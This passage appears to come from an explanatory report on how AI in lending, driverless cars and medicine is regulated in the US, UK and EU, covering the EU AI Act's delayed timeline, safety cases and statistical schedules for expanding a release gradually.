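The new guidance explicitly excludes generative AI and AI agents, according to *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, a summary by the consultancy Patomak. The guidance therefore covers an ordinary statistical model that scores loan applications but not a language model doing the same job. Patomak also says the guidance applies to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, but the FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) states that it applies to every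 institution the agency supervises and is expected to be most relevant to those above that size.

Banks that use language models must still obey the law, including the ban on credit discrimination. According to KPMG (2026), supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, but they can act when poor risk management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The agencies also plan to ask for information about generative AI. Until they issue more specific guidance, each bank must decide how much validation a language system needs.

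The United States relies mainly on carmakers to certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards. NHTSA can then investigate and seek recalls, as it has with Waymo, and states can impose their own limits. In the EU, an authority must approve each type of vehicle before it is sold, and makers of fully automated vehicles must also show that they manage safety properly during design and use.

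Developers often present this evidence as a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each step. A safety case can combine simulations, track tests and road data, which helps when no practical amount of driving could show whether the system is safe enough. However, it may omit a hazard that neither the developer nor the reviewer thought of. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets the target at the safety of "careful and competent" human drivers, a higher standard than the average used by Kalra and Paddock, which includes drunk and distracted drivers. Systems that only assist a driver generally face lighter rules, because the law still holds the driver responsible.

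**The EU AI Act.** The Act sets requirements for high-risk AI, including testing, record-keeping and human oversight. Its list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes assessing people's creditworthiness and sorting emergency patients by urgency. But the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed these requirements. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, they now apply as follows:

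| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the Act's other rules |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for the high-risk uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices |

In December 2026, a bank in the EU can use a language system to assess creditworthiness without yet meeting the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, although other laws on credit and data still apply. The Act mostly leaves cars to vehicle approval law.

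According to the July regulation, the delay is partly due to missing technical standards, which would specify how companies can comply. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and the rest are still in development.

The regulation also narrows the definition of a *safety component*, a category that can make AI in a regulated product high-risk. The definition now depends on whether the provider intends the AI to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. AI meant only for user assistance, convenience or efficiency does not count. However, a system sold as a convenience can still cause harm if people rely on it for safety. Diagnostic software can still be high-risk as a medical device in its own right.

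Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has delayed rules that demand too much without fixing them. Someone who thinks the requirements are sensible could instead object that the delay leaves people without those protections for longer.

### The cost of waiting

Waiting for evidence does harm if the system is better than what people have now. Kalra and Paddock warn that a test can wrongly fail a safe technology as well as pass a dangerous one. In the table above, a fleet with 80% fewer deaths than human drivers has a 45% chance of failing the test that allows no deaths.

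The harm from wrongly deploying or withholding a system depends on how much it would be used. At the 2013 rate, 10 billion miles of human driving would result in about 109 deaths. If the death rate for driverless cars were 20% lower or higher, wrongly keeping them off the road or releasing them for those miles would lead to about 22 extra deaths. For a limited release of 1 billion miles, the difference would be about two deaths. That distance is too short to detect a 20% difference, but it would probably be enough to detect an 80% improvement or a serious fault.

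In medicine, a system should be compared with the care a patient would otherwise receive. Brodeur and colleagues point to a shortage of primary care doctors in almost every country. A chatbot that would be a poor substitute for a same-day appointment might still help someone who cannot see a doctor at all. But to justify a release, the system has to improve on existing care, even where that care is poor. In the British trial, people using language models chose the right course of action no more often than people using their normal sources. In the Kenyan trial, the adjusted estimate implied one treatment failure avoided in roughly 220 visits, but the result was also consistent with one extra failure in about 630.

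The case for an early release is usually weaker in lending. Most banks already have a working process, so if they wait, they lose staff time and perhaps some good customers whom a better system would have approved. A bank can measure these losses during silent running, without refusing anyone a loan on the system's advice.

An organisation can use the same statistics to decide how quickly to expand a release. After *n* cases without serious harm, the rate of serious harm is probably below 3/*n*, so the next *n* cases should cause no more than about three serious harms on average. It can therefore keep doubling the total number of cases without raising that limit, as long as no serious harm occurs. Starting from 100 supervised cases, it would pass a million after 14 doublings. Jumping straight from 100 cases to a million could plausibly cause 30,000 serious harms.

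This schedule works only if the organisation finds each harm before the next doubling, stops to investigate when one occurs, and reviews the evidence again after an update. The schedule can be fast when errors show up within days, as with most missed emergencies, but must be much slower when harm takes months or years to appear, as with a missed cancer or a loan the borrower cannot repay.
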